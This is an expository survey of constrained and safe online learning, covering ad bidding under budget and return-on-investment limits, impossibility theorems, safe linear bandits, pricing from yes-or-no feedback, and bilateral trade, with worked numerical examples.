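The usual approach is to be optimistic about the payoff and cautious about the cost. The bidder considers only bids whose highest plausible spending is within the limit, and picks the one with the highest plausible profit. The highest plausible spending for a bid of 0.2 is 0.12, which is over the limit of 0.11, so the bidder bids 0 and earns nothing. A doubly optimistic bidder considers every bid whose lowest plausible spending is within the limit. For a bid of 0.2 that is 0.08, so it bids 0.2 and earns 0.40 per auction. It would have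 made the same choice if the true chance of winning had been 0.6 and the spending 0.12, and would have discovered the mistake only by overspending.

More data helps the cautious bidder, up to a point. With full feedback and the DKW band, the allowance falls to 0.05 after 738 observations, and the bidder can then expect to pass 0.2. If the limit were exactly 0.10, no amount of data would be enough, because the upper end of a valid band is always above the true value.

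### Daily bids under a budget and a return target

*Safe Online Bid Optimization with Return-On-Investment and Budget Constraints subject to Uncertainty* (Castiglioni, Nuara and colleagues, 2022) studies this choice for an advertiser with several subcampaigns. Each day the advertiser picks one bid per subcampaign from a finite list. The aim is to maximise revenue while keeping the day's expected spending within a budget β and its expected revenue at or above λ times the expected spending. According to the paper, no advertising platform enforces a return target for the advertiser, and some do not allow a daily budget.

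The number of clicks each bid brings and the cost of each bid are unknown. The method estimates both with Gaussian processes, a form of regression that assumes neighbouring bids have similar results and gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every bid. A planner then searches for the best combination of bids. Even if clicks and costs were known, no polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee any fixed fraction of the best revenue unless P = NP, so the planner rounds revenues and costs to a grid and solves the rounded problem exactly.

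The two main algorithms, GCB and GCB_safe, differ only in the estimates they give the planner.

| Estimate | GCB | GCB_safe |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, in the goal | High | High |
| Revenue, in the return target | High | Low |
| Cost, in both limits | Low | High |

"High" and "low" mean the estimate plus or minus √b standard deviations, where b = 2 ln(π²NQTt²/(3δ)) for N subcampaigns, Q possible bids, T days in total, t days so far and failure probability δ. In the first experiment, with 5 subcampaigns, 201 bids, 60 days and δ = 0.2, √b grows from about 5.3 on the second day to 6.6 on the last. GCB_safe also needs a set of bids known to be within the limits, such as zero in every subcampaign, to use if no other plan passes the cautious test.

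GCB's regret grows roughly like √T, but the algorithm can break a limit almost every day. Whenever the confidence bounds hold, its cost estimates are all below the true costs, so a plan that uses up the whole budget according to those estimates will overspend. The regret bound is also weaker evidence of good performance because regret is measured against the best revenue possible within the limits, and an algorithm can beat that benchmark by overspending.

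GCB_safe, by contrast, has an expected number of violations of at most δ, however long it runs, but its regret can grow in proportion to T. If the best bids exactly use up a limit, their cautious cost is always above that limit, so GCB_safe never chooses them. If the list of bids is finite and the best ones leave some slack, GCB_safe can choose them once its allowance is smaller than the slack.

### Why no algorithm can guarantee both

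Castiglioni and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0 and any T, no algorithm can guarantee both regret below (1/2 − ε)T and fewer than (1/2 − ε)T expected violations, so the conflict does not come from a flaw in either algorithm.

The proof uses one campaign with a budget of 1 and two possible bids. Bidding 0 costs and earns nothing. Bidding 1 earns 1, and its cost varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1. If its average cost is exactly 1, the advertiser should bid 1 every day. If its average cost is slightly higher, say 1.001, the advertiser should never bid 1.

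These averages are hard to tell apart even with 10,000 days of data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily observations separate two distributions, is 0.001²/2 per observation, or at most 0.005 in total. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of days on which an algorithm bids 1 can differ by at most 5 percentage points between the two situations. An algorithm that bids 1 on 60% of days when the average cost is 1 loses 4,000 in revenue. When the average cost is 1.001, it bids 1 on at least 55% of days and breaks the budget at least 5,500 times. For any share, the revenue lost in the first situation and the number of violations in the second add up to at least 9,500.

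The theorem concerns the worst case, so an advertiser whose best bids are well inside the limits may not face this dilemma.

### Allow a small tolerance

The proof depends on telling a cost of 1 from a cost of 1.001. An advertiser willing to spend up to 1.1 doesn't need to tell them apart, because bidding 1 passes the cautious test for a budget of 1.1 at either cost when the allowance is below about 0.05.

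Castiglioni and colleagues turn this into an algorithm by running GCB_safe with a return target of λ − ψ and a budget of β + φ. They prove that if the tolerances ψ and φ are large enough, regret against the best plan for the original limits grows roughly as √T. Under the same condition, the expected number of days outside the relaxed limits is at most δ.

The tolerances in the theorem are large. The formula for φ is

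φ = 2N√(2 ln(π²NQT³/(3δ′))) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily noise and δ′ is at most δ. This is twice the error allowance for a standard deviation of σ, added up over all the subcampaigns. It has to be large because a cautious algorithm cannot collect data on bids that it refuses to place. With the settings of the first experiment, in which σ is 1, φ is at least 66 on a budget of 100. An advertiser would hardly call that a small overspend.

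The authors expect the required tolerance to matter less for larger campaigns. For the return target, they argue that the minimum ψ tends to zero as optimal spending grows, because clicks level off as spending increases.

### What the simulations found

The evidence for small tolerances comes from simulations that Castiglioni and colleagues based on data from AdsHotel, an Italian agency in the hotel booking market. They ran each algorithm 100 times in each setting.

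In the first experiment, the budget was 100, the return target was 10, and only the budget affected the best plan. In more than half of runs, GCB overspent throughout the 60 days and missed the return target for the first seven days. GCB_safe kept to both limits in over 90% of runs, and its median revenue was similar to GCB's after day 15. But in about a tenth of runs, it had still not reached the best plan by the end.

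With the budget raised to 300 so that only the return target mattered, GCB missed the target for the whole period and earned more than the best plan within the limits. GCB_safe learned slowly, but a tolerance of 0.05 on the target, or 0.5%, was enough for it to approach the best revenue, and its median return stayed on target. The paper's formula would require ψ above 0.4 in this setting, so the theorem does not explain the result.

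The last experiment covered ten randomly generated scenarios over 57 days. The return target affected the best plan in all ten. The table shows the average results across the scenarios.

| Algorithm | Revenue relative to GCB | Days below the return target | Days over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCB | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| GCB_safe | 56% | 2% | 0% |
| GCB_safe, tolerance 0.05 | 66% | 4.5% | 0% |
| GCB_safe, tolerance 0.10 | 78% | 60% | 0% |

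GCB earned its revenue by breaking the limits, so the cautious versions came closer to the best permitted plan than the first column shows. Results still varied widely, and in one scenario GCB_safe earned only 22% of GCB's revenue.

GCB_safe missed the target on about 1.2 days per run. With δ = 0.2, as in the first experiment, the theorem would allow only 0.2 days per run. The gap is possibly because the theorem assumes a correct Gaussian process, while the experiment simulated saturating curves and used Gaussian process settings estimated from the data.

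With a tolerance of 0.10, 60% of days fell below target, but the shortfall was at most 0.10 on nearly all of them, so an advertiser who sees the target as approximate may well prefer this version.

### Count the violations or add up the excess

Researchers measure violations in at least three ways. They can count the rounds over the limit, add up the excess in those rounds, or calculate a net total in which rounds below the limit offset those above it.

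In the proof's example, an advertiser who bids 1 for 10,000 days at an average cost of 1.001 exceeds the budget every day, but by only 10 in total. By contrast, consider a clinical trial based on an example in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022). One treatment has a benefit of 0.5 and no risk, and another has a benefit of 1 and a risk of 1. If the limit is an average risk of 0.1 over 10,000 patients, the most effective plan gives the risky treatment to 1,000 of them.

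| Plan | Rounds over the limit | Total excess | Net excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid 1 every day at a cost of 1.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky treatment for 1,000 patients | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |

The net total works for spending limits, since an advertiser can save on one day what it overspent on another. Deng and colleagues apply their ROI constraint to totals over all auctions. The net total does not work for patient safety, because treating one person safely does not undo the harm to another. The number of violations is appropriate when crossing the line matters in itself, as with a legal limit. The total excess is appropriate when small violations do little harm.

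These differences explain several results that seem to contradict the impossibility theorem. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) proves regret of order √T and zero violation after a time that does not depend on T. The violation is a net total, so later underspending can offset earlier overspending. In the example above, skipping ten bids would bring the net excess below zero. The result also requires slack in the constraints, meaning that some plan stays strictly inside every limit.

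Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama's doubly optimistic rule keeps every option whose lowest plausible risk is within the limit and plays the one with the highest plausible reward. An option that exceeds the limit by Γ drops out after about (ln T)/Γ² plays, just as a clearly worse option does under ordinary optimism. The rule therefore plays unsafe options only about ln T times when Γ is fixed and T grows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which picks Γ after T. With Γ = 0.001, for example, 1/Γ² is a million, so the bound doesn't limit unsafe plays in the first 10,000 rounds.

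The total loss has a bound that does not depend on Γ. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama count each round's loss as the lost reward or the excess risk, whichever is larger, and prove that the expected total is at most

√(28KT ln T) + 6K ln ln T + 32

for K options. With two options and 10,000 rounds, this is about 2,300. An option that is barely unsafe can break the limit in every round, but each violation adds very little.

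When actions are combinations of features, such as a mixture of drugs, the learner must also find the boundary of the safe region. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) proves that every method has some problem on which the lost reward or the total excess is at least of order √T, even if all the inferior corner solutions are clearly worse or clearly unsafe. This is because data can locate the best point on the boundary only to within about 1/√T. The paper's doubly optimistic algorithm keeps the lost reward to order (ln T)² but lets the excess grow to order √T. If the learner ignores violations smaller than a fixed ε, both are of order (ln T)².

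They argue that many real limits tolerate slight breaches. A safe level for a liver-function score is a judgement on a continuous scale, and a limit on average risk already lets some individuals have bad reactions. This is a good reason to choose double optimism when the threshold has a safety margin, but not when even a slight breach is unacceptable.

### Guarantee each supplier a minimum income

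A limit can also be a minimum. In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025) consider a film platform where users ask for a genre and get a recommendation from one of several providers. Each provider must earn a minimum average revenue across all the genres. If the platform knew how well each provider did in each genre, it could find the best recommendation probabilities by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear limits.

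The platform does not know the revenues, so both rules solve the linear program with estimates. OLP (optimistic linear programming) uses high estimates in both the goal and the minimums. OPLP (optimistic-pessimistic linear programming) uses high estimates in the goal and low ones in the minimums. If the low estimates make the minimums impossible to meet, OPLP uses OLP's solution for that round.

For example, suppose there is one genre, and recommending provider A earns 1 on average, while provider B earns 0.5. B must earn at least 0.1 per user, averaged over all users, so the best plan recommends B to 20% of users and earns 0.90 per user from both providers combined. Suppose the platform already knows A's revenue and estimates B's as 0.5, with an allowance of 0.1.

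| Rule | Estimate for B in the minimum | Share of users sent to B | B's actual revenue | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLP | 0.6 | 16.7% | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| Best plan | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| OPLP | 0.4 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.875 |

OLP sends B too few users because it overestimates what each one is worth, while OPLP sends too many. The providers bear the loss from OLP's error, and the platform bears the loss from OPLP's. Both errors shrink like 1/√t as data accumulate, so each adds up to order √T over T rounds.

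Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, adding up shortfalls without letting surpluses offset them. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors in the √T terms.

| Rule | Regret | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| OLP | (ln T)²/ρ | (ln T)²/ρ + √(mT) |
| OPLP | (1/γ² + 1/ρ²)(ln T)² + √(mT) | Λ(ln T)²/γ² |

Here m is the number of providers whose minimum is binding, meaning they earn exactly the minimum under the best plan. Λ is the sum of all the minimums. The gap ρ measures how clearly the best set of binding limits differs from any other. The margin γ is the largest amount by which the platform could exceed every minimum at once. If no minimum is binding, m is zero and neither rule has a √T term. If the minimums are barely achievable, γ is small and OPLP's bounds become very large.

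The paper also shows that, near one problem with three providers and three genres, no rule can keep regret plus shortfall below order √T. A platform can therefore choose who bears the losses from learning, but in general it cannot avoid them.

With a single genre, the platform can do slightly better. The best plan has to recommend every provider regularly to meet the minimums, so the platform learns about all of them without extra exploration, and earlier work achieved regret that stays bounded as T grows. With several genres and more than two providers, the best plan always leaves some provider out of some genre. The platform gets no data on that provider in that genre unless it deliberately explores, and in the paper's example problem this forces regret of at least order ln T.

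### When safety and low regret are compatible

Suppose the spending limit in the running example is exactly 0.10. A cautious bidder can never show that a bid of 0.2 meets this limit, but can randomize between bids of 0.2 and 0. If the chance of winning with 0.2 could be as high as 0.6, bidding 0.2 in 83% of auctions keeps average spending at or below 0.10. The bidder then earns 0.33 per auction, compared with 0.40 from always bidding 0.2. With an allowance of w for error in the estimated chance of winning, the loss per auction is about 0.8w, which shrinks as the data accumulate. The total loss grows like √T instead of T, and expected spending never exceeds the limit.

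This works because the bidder knows a safe action and can move gradually from it towards the best one. The set of possible choices is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. In the impossibility theorem, the bidder can bid only 0 or 1.

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, give the general version. Let τ be the limit on average cost and c₀ the known cost of the safe action. If the best policy costs τ and the cost allowance is w, its cautious cost is at most τ + 2w. A mixture passes the cautious test if it gives the best policy a share of

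(τ − c₀)/(τ − c₀ + 2w)

and the safe action the rest. With w = 0.02, the learner gives up 9% of the best policy when τ − c₀ is 0.4, and 29% when it is 0.1.

The usual optimism argument requires the chosen policy's estimated reward to be at least the best policy's true reward, but the cautious cost test may have excluded the best policy. Pacchiano and colleagues solve this by making the reward allowance wider than the cost allowance by a factor of (2 + τ − c₀)/(τ − c₀), where τ is the cost limit and c₀ is the cost of a known safe action. The factor is 6 when the gap τ − c₀ is 0.4 and 21 when it is 0.1. Their regret bound is of order d√T/(τ − c₀) for d features and T rounds, so a safe action with a cost close to the limit helps little.

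Randomising keeps only the average within the limit. In the clinical trial above, the best mixture under Pacchiano and colleagues' definition still gives the risky treatment to one patient in ten, which is why Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama reject this approach for medicine. This problem doesn't arise if the action can vary continuously, as a dose can, because a smaller dose is safer for every patient.

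*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) gives an early algorithm for continuous actions, which explores first and then chooses optimistically while staying within the limit. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) points out that the safe region only has to expand in the direction of the best action, so the learner does not have to map all of it.

The regret then has two parts, which *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023) describes as the loss from optimistic actions and the loss from keeping within the constraints. *Safety by Design* (2026) uses the same split for a limit on the realised cost instead of the average cost. The first part is at most proportional to the error in the reward estimate, and the second is at most proportional to the error in the cost estimate divided by the limit. Both errors shrink with data, so neither part has to grow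 in proportion to T.

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) applies the idea to controlling a machine with unknown dynamics. The algorithm computes an optimistic control policy, then mixes in a known safe policy until the result passes a cautious test. Its regret is of order √T, while the best earlier bound for systems with several dimensions was T^(2/3). The two bounds are not directly comparable, because the earlier work required the machine to stay within its limits under every possible disturbance, and the new one requires this only with a set probability at each step.

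Safety adds even less regret if the best action is well inside the limit. Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require every action to earn at least 1 − α times the reward of a known baseline. The best action earns at least as much as the baseline, so it always exceeds this minimum. Until the learner has enough data to confirm this, it plays the baseline with a small random change. If the baseline earns 0.5, α is 0.1 and the unknown reward weights have length at most 1, the random part can make up about 3% of the action. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the safety requirement then adds only lower-order terms to the regret.

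## Learn from yes-or-no answers, where no uniform bound exists

The DKW inequality does not apply to yes-or-no feedback, which gives the bidder only a win rate at each bid it has tried. If F can jump, no amount of such data gives a useful error bound for the bids in between.

### A jump between two tested bids

Suppose the bidder in the running example tries every multiple of 0.1 many times. As before, the bidder learns only that the second jump is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.6. The simplest estimate of F carries each win rate forward to the next tested bid, so it stays at 0.5 until the bid reaches 0.6, but the true curve jumps to 1 at 0.55. At a bid of 0.59 the estimate is wrong by 0.5, and more auctions at the same bids would not reduce this error.

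Estimating F differently inside the gap doesn't help, because the true F(0.59) could be 1 or 0.5, and even a guess of 0.75 could be wrong by 0.25. The bidder can keep halving the gap by testing bids inside it. After 20 halvings the gap is only about a ten-millionth wide, but F inside it is as uncertain as before.

*Pricing Query Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a seller who posts prices. If every customer values the item at the same unknown amount, the seller can narrow down that amount but never find it exactly. At prices within the remaining range, the share of customers who would buy could be either 0 or 1, so any estimate of that share could still be off by 0.5 or more at some price.

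### A limit on the slope restores the bound

The bound returns if the bidder knows a limit L on the slope of F, meaning that F rises by at most L × d between two bids a distance d apart. Suppose the tested bids divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal steps, and each win rate is within ε of the truth. Between two neighbouring tested bids, F rises by at most L/K. Carrying each win rate forward therefore gives an error of at most

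ε + L/K

at every bid. The bidder reduces ε with more trials at each bid and L/K with a finer grid.

No value of L works for the running example, because F jumps. If the rival's higher bid were spread evenly between 0.54 and 0.56, L would be 25. A grid of ten steps would give L/K = 2.5, which is useless because a probability is at most 1, and the bidder would need 500 steps to bring L/K down to 0.05. The value of L also has to come from outside the data, because F could rise steeply between two tested bids, just as it could jump there.

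Learning from yes-or-no feedback takes many auctions even when the slope is gentle. With L = 1 and a target error of 0.05, one reasonable design tests 60 bids and estimates the win rate at each to within about 0.033. With 95% confidence and a union bound, that takes about 3,500 auctions per bid, or 210,000 in all. A bidder who saw the rival's bids would need 738 auctions.

### Lévy distance allows a sideways shift

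In the example the estimate puts the second jump at 0.6 instead of 0.55, which is a small mistake about where the jump is. The sup-norm error measures only vertical gaps, so it reports 0.5. Lévy distance allows a small error in both directions. The Lévy distance between F and an estimate F̂ is the smallest ε for which

F(x − ε) − ε ≤ F̂(x) ≤ F(x + ε) + ε

at every x. In the example it is 0.05, because moving the estimated jump 0.05 to the left makes the curves identical.

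A grid always gives a small Lévy distance, with no limit on the slope. Let h be the step between tested bids, and let b be the last tested bid at or below x. Then x − h is below b, and since F never falls,

F(x − h) ≤ F(b) ≤ F(x).

The estimate at x is the win rate at b, which is within ε of F(b), so the Lévy distance is at most the larger of h and ε. To get within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the bidder can test 20 bids about 1,340 times each, or about 26,700 auctions in total. That is about 36 times as many as a bidder with full feedback needs, but the method requires no assumption about F.

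### Move the bid instead of the estimate

Acting directly on the estimate can be unsafe even when the Lévy distance is small. Suppose the estimate puts the jump at 0.54 instead of 0.55, a Lévy distance of 0.01. The best bid under the estimate is 0.54, which misses the jump and earns only 0.23. Adding the error of 0.01 to the bid gives 0.55, which earns 0.45.

Here the bidder raises the bid, whereas the earlier sections moved the estimate up or down by its error allowance. The definition of Lévy distance gives F(b + ε) ≥ F̂(b) − ε. If a bidder whose value is at most 1 plans to bid b but bids b + ε, the true profit is therefore at most 2ε below the forecast for b. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that a seller can similarly charge ε less than the best price under the estimate.

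A bidder who uses only tested bids doesn't need to estimate the curve between them. Let b* be the best bid, and let b⁺ be the lowest tested bid at or above it. Raising the bid from b* to b⁺ never loses an auction that b* would have won, and it adds at most h to the payment, so

(v − b⁺)F(b⁺) ≥ (v − b⁺)F(b*) ≥ (v − b*)F(b*) − h.

This assumes that b⁺ is no higher than the value v. If b⁺ is higher, even the best bid earns less than h, so the bidder loses little by bidding 0.

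In the running example, the best bid is 0.55 and the next tested bid is 0.6, which earns 0.40 instead of 0.45. The nearest tested bid below, 0.5, earns only 0.25. The bidder still has to find the best tested bid from estimated win rates. If every forecast profit is within η of the truth, choosing the highest one adds a loss of at most 2η, so the total loss is at most h + 2η.

Mathematicians call a payoff with this property one-sided Lipschitz, meaning it cannot change faster than a fixed rate in one direction but may jump in the other. The property holds in every auction, whatever the rival bids, as well as on average. *Learning to Bid Optimally and Efficiently in Adversarial First-price Auctions* (2020) uses only this property of the payoff to prove regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a bidder with full feedback whose rivals may bid in any way. Deng and colleagues use the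 upward shift in their algorithm for bidding under a return target.

### How many customers a seller must ask

Paes Leme and colleagues call each price that a seller posts to a new customer a pricing query. They ask how few queries are enough, ignoring the revenue lost while testing. This matches practice at many companies, which use about 1% of traffic for experiments and keep the current price on the rest. They argue that running a learning algorithm on all the traffic would make the system less stable and give bidders more reason to manipulate it.

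The table shows the numbers needed, up to constants and logarithmic factors, when values lie between 0 and 1. For the CDF, ε is the Lévy distance, and for the best price it is the lost revenue per customer. The last two columns give the figures for ε = 0.01.

| Goal | Distribution | Pricing queries | Full values | Queries at ε = 0.01 | Values at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDF | Any | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
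| CDF | Regular | 1/ε^2.5 | 1/ε² | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Best price | Any | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Best price | Regular | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Best price | Monotone hazard rate | 1/ε² | 1/ε^1.5 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The 1/ε³ comes from testing 1/ε prices about 1/ε² times each. For an arbitrary distribution, the seller cannot do better, even if it only wants to find a good price. Paes Leme and colleagues prove this with a distribution for which every multiple of ε earns the same revenue except one, which earns slightly more. Testing the other prices doesn't help the seller locate the better one, so it has to test them all. Seeing a customer's full value is more informative than a yes-or-no answer because it shows what the customer would have done at every price.

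Some quantities can be estimated from yes-or-no answers with no more customers than if each customer revealed their full value. To estimate the median, Paes Leme and colleagues start with the whole range of values, post the middle price until it is clear whether more or less than half of customers buy, keep the half of the range that contains the median, and repeat. They stop at a price that half of customers accept, to within ε. The number of halvings depends on how tightly values cluster around the median. With ε = 0.03, it takes about six if values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and about 20 if the middle 2% of customers have values within a millionth of one another.

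This method fails when the distribution of values has an atom at the median. Suppose 10% of customers value the item at exactly the median, 45% value it less and 45% value it more. Sales drop from 55% to 45% of customers as the price passes the atom, so no price sells to exactly half of them and the halving never ends. A seller who wants revenue has an easier task, because a price just below the atom still sells to at least 55% of customers and loses very little revenue on each sale.

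### Why a good price can cost less than the whole curve

For regular distributions, whose virtual value never falls as the customer's value rises, finding the best price takes about 1/ε² queries, and estimating the CDF takes more. Finding the price takes fewer because of a property that Paes Leme and colleagues call relative flatness. Suppose prices of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 all earn about the same. With an arbitrary distribution, a price of 0.55 could still earn up to 0.05 more than 0.5. With a regular distribution, it cannot earn much more than the four tested prices, so the seller can discard most of the range between them.

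The algorithm divides a range of prices into four equal parts, tests the dividing points and the ends, and drops the parts that cannot contain a much better price. It never has more than three ranges left to examine. The number of steps grows like the cube of log(1/ε), and each step takes about 1/ε² queries.

Learning the whole CDF means checking every part of the range. Starting from a uniform distribution, Paes Leme and colleagues raise the density slightly and then lower it over a stretch of length 4√ε. This moves the CDF by up to ε inside the stretch and nowhere else, and the distribution stays regular. Detecting the change takes about 1/ε² queries at prices inside the stretch. There are about 1/√ε such stretches, so checking them all takes about 1/ε^2.5 queries. Most stretches lie far from the best price, so a seller who wants only a price can ignore them.

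Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues (2023), in *Description Complexity of Regular Distributions*, give a method that needs at most 1/ε^2.5 queries, up to logarithmic factors. It tests prices more densely where the density of values changes quickly. They also prove that the number rises back to 1/ε³ for a mixture of two regular distributions. A seller with two kinds of customer may therefore need as many queries to learn the CDF as one who knows nothing about the market.

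Both papers assume that the seller knows the range of values. *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proves that without this knowledge, no fixed number of queries can guarantee a set percentage of the best revenue, even if values are uniformly distributed. A seller who posts a price of 1 and makes no sale cannot tell whether customers would pay 0.1 or a billionth. For the families of distributions the paper studies, seeing one customer's exact value is enough, because it shows the rough scale. The seller can then rely on queries alone.

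More full values do not always reduce the number of queries. For regular and monotone hazard rate distributions, Jin and colleagues prove that having a small fixed fraction of the values needed to learn without queries reduces the number of queries by at most a constant factor. For a broader family that they call quasi-MHR, the number of queries needed falls gradually as the number of values grows. For a relative error of 1%, ignoring constant factors, the seller could use one value and 1,000,000 queries, 1,000 values and 100,000 queries, or 10,000 values and no queries.

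### Regret from posted prices

A shop that learns on all its customers also cares about the revenue it loses while learning. Suppose it has T customers, experiments on 1/ε³ customers, and then posts the best price it found, which loses about ε per customer. The total loss is at most about 1/ε³ + εT. With 10,000 customers, a good choice of ε is about 0.1, which gives a loss of at most about 2,000.

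The shop can do better by moving towards the better prices as it learns. With K equally spaced prices, rounding the best price down to the grid loses at most 1/K per customer, or T/K in total. Learning which of the K prices is best loses about √(KT) with the optimistic rule described earlier. These two losses are equal when K = T^(1/3), so regret is of order T^(2/3). With 10,000 customers, the shop would use about 22 prices and lose about 464 from each source. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) calls this grid the standard approach and notes that it works for any one-sided Lipschitz payoff.

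Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton worked out the regret rates for posted prices in 2003, in a paper that later won the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*. They studied customers who all have the same value, customers whose values are independent draws from one distribution, and customers whose values follow an arbitrary sequence. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet (2018), in *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*, summarise the rates for the last two:

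- With independent draws and no further assumption, regret is at least of order T^(2/3), so the grid above cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors.
- If revenue has a single smooth peak, regret of order √(T log T) is possible, and no method can do much better than √T.
- With an arbitrary sequence of values, regret against the best fixed price is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

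When the revenue curve has a smooth peak, revenue is nearly flat around the best price. Rounding to a grid of K prices then loses about 1/K² in revenue per customer instead of 1/K, so a coarser grid is enough. Kleinberg and Leighton's algorithm uses (T/log T)^(1/4) prices, which is about six when T is 10,000 customers.

If all customers have the same value, regret grows only like log log T. The seller starts with a low price and raises it in equal steps until a customer refuses. The value must then lie between the last two prices, so the seller repeats the process within that range, using the square of the previous step size. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536, five stages are enough for 10,000 customers, and a sixth is enough for a billion. Each stage loses at most about 2 in revenue, at most 1 from its single possible refusal and at most about 1 in total from the accepted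 prices. Ordinary halving would take 30 test prices for a billion customers and could lose a sale at each one.

*Optimal No-Regret Learning for One-Sided Lipschitz Functions* (Duetting, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2023) extends the log log T rate to every one-sided Lipschitz payoff, however many jumps it has. One application is a contract that pays a worker a share of the output, because raising the share slightly costs the employer at most that fraction of the output and never makes the worker try less. The larger rates above still apply when customers differ and each sale is a noisy signal of demand. The constant in the log log T bound does not depend on the payoff, so those larger rates come from having to repeat each test to average out the noise, not from jumps alone.

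### Searching for a few atoms

A market with K types of customer, each with its own value, falls between the cases of identical customers and an arbitrary distribution. Demand then drops in K steps as the price rises, and the best price is at the edge of one of them. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues do not assume that the seller knows the K values, or even K. Their algorithm first searches for the edges by repeated halving until each price interval that contains a large drop in demand is no wider than 1/√T. It then treats the prices it has found as the options of an ordinary bandit problem.

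With 10,000 customers, the gaps are at most 0.01 wide, so pricing at the lower end of a gap loses at most 0.01 per customer compared with pricing at the edge itself. That is at most 100 in total. Total regret is of order √(KT log T), plus a constant that depends on the distance between neighbouring values. No algorithm can do much better than √(KT), even if it knows the K values in advance.

Even when one price is clearly ahead of the others the seller knows about, a small atom elsewhere can make a different price better. Suppose half of customers value the item at 0.5 and the rest at 0, so the best price is 0.5. In a second market, 1% of customers value it at 0.495 instead of 0. A price of 0.495 then sells to 51% of customers and earns about 0.2525 per customer, compared with 0.25 at a price of 0.5.

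A seller needs thousands of customers to distinguish a purchase rate of 51% from one of 50%. Testing a price of 0.495 on all 10,000 customers loses 25 if the rate at that price is 50%, and never testing it loses about 25 if the rate is 51%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use this argument to show that regret can grow like √T with only three types, whereas it grows like log T in an ordinary bandit problem with a clear best option. Regret is again logarithmic if the seller knows a minimum size for the drops in demand, because the seller can then stop looking for smaller ones.

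### Ask a more informative question

A shop can learn more from each customer by offering a second option. Suppose the full version of a product costs 0.60, and a basic version that is worth half as much to every customer costs 0.25. Customers who value the full version below 0.50 buy neither, those between 0.50 and 0.70 buy the basic version, and those above 0.70 buy the full one. When a customer buys the basic version, the shop therefore learns both a lower and an upper bound on that customer's value.

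Dai, Lin and Slivkins (2026), in *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing*, explain why this helps. Suppose 1% of all customers have values in a narrow interval, and the seller wants to know whether those values lie in its lower or upper half. At a posted price in the middle of the interval, the sales rate differs by one percentage point between the two cases, say 50% versus 49%, and detecting that difference takes about 10,000 customers. If the seller instead offers an option that only customers in the lower half choose, its sales rate is either 0% or 1%, which takes about 100 customers to detect. Checking 100 such intervals would take about 1,000,000 customers with posted prices and 10,000 with these options.

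Two options therefore give the same rates as seeing every customer's value, up to logarithmic factors.

| Distribution of values | One posted price | Two options | Regret at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | T^(2/3) | √T | 464 and 100 |
| Monotone hazard rate | √T | T^(1/3) | 100 and 22 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm does not need to know which row applies. It tests candidate prices in stages, drops those that are clearly worse, and uses the one-sided property to save tests. If two prices p < p′ are both within Δ of the best revenue, the share of customers with values between them is at most (p′ − p + Δ)/p. For prices of 0.50 and 0.52 and Δ = 0.01, that is 6%. A small share has a small variance, so the seller needs few customers to estimate it.

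The seller still cannot locate an atom exactly with any finite number of options, but it doesn't have to because of the one-sided property. The method assumes that customers choose what is best for them now and do not try to influence later prices. It also requires a second version of the product, and a bidder in a first-price auction has nothing comparable to offer.

### When a shift in either direction can lose a trade

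Moving the action works only if one direction is safe. In bilateral trade, a broker names a price to a seller and a buyer, and they trade if the price is at least the seller's value and at most the buyer's. Raising the price may make the buyer refuse, and lowering it may make the seller refuse, so neither direction is safe.

Suppose the seller values the item at 0 or 0.37 and the buyer values it at 0.37 or 1, independently and with even odds. A price of exactly 0.37 always leads to a trade, with an average gain of 0.50. Any lower price gives an average gain of at most about 0.34, and any higher price at most about 0.41. However closely the broker estimates 0.37, it loses at least 0.09 on average in every round unless it names that exact price.

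Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral Trade*, prove that regret can grow in proportion to T in such cases, even when the seller's and buyer's values are independent. If both values also have densities with a known upper limit, which is the slope assumption again, regret falls to order T^(2/3). With the density limit but correlated values, regret can still grow in proportion to T. If the broker sees both values after each round, regret is of order √T with no assumption about densities.

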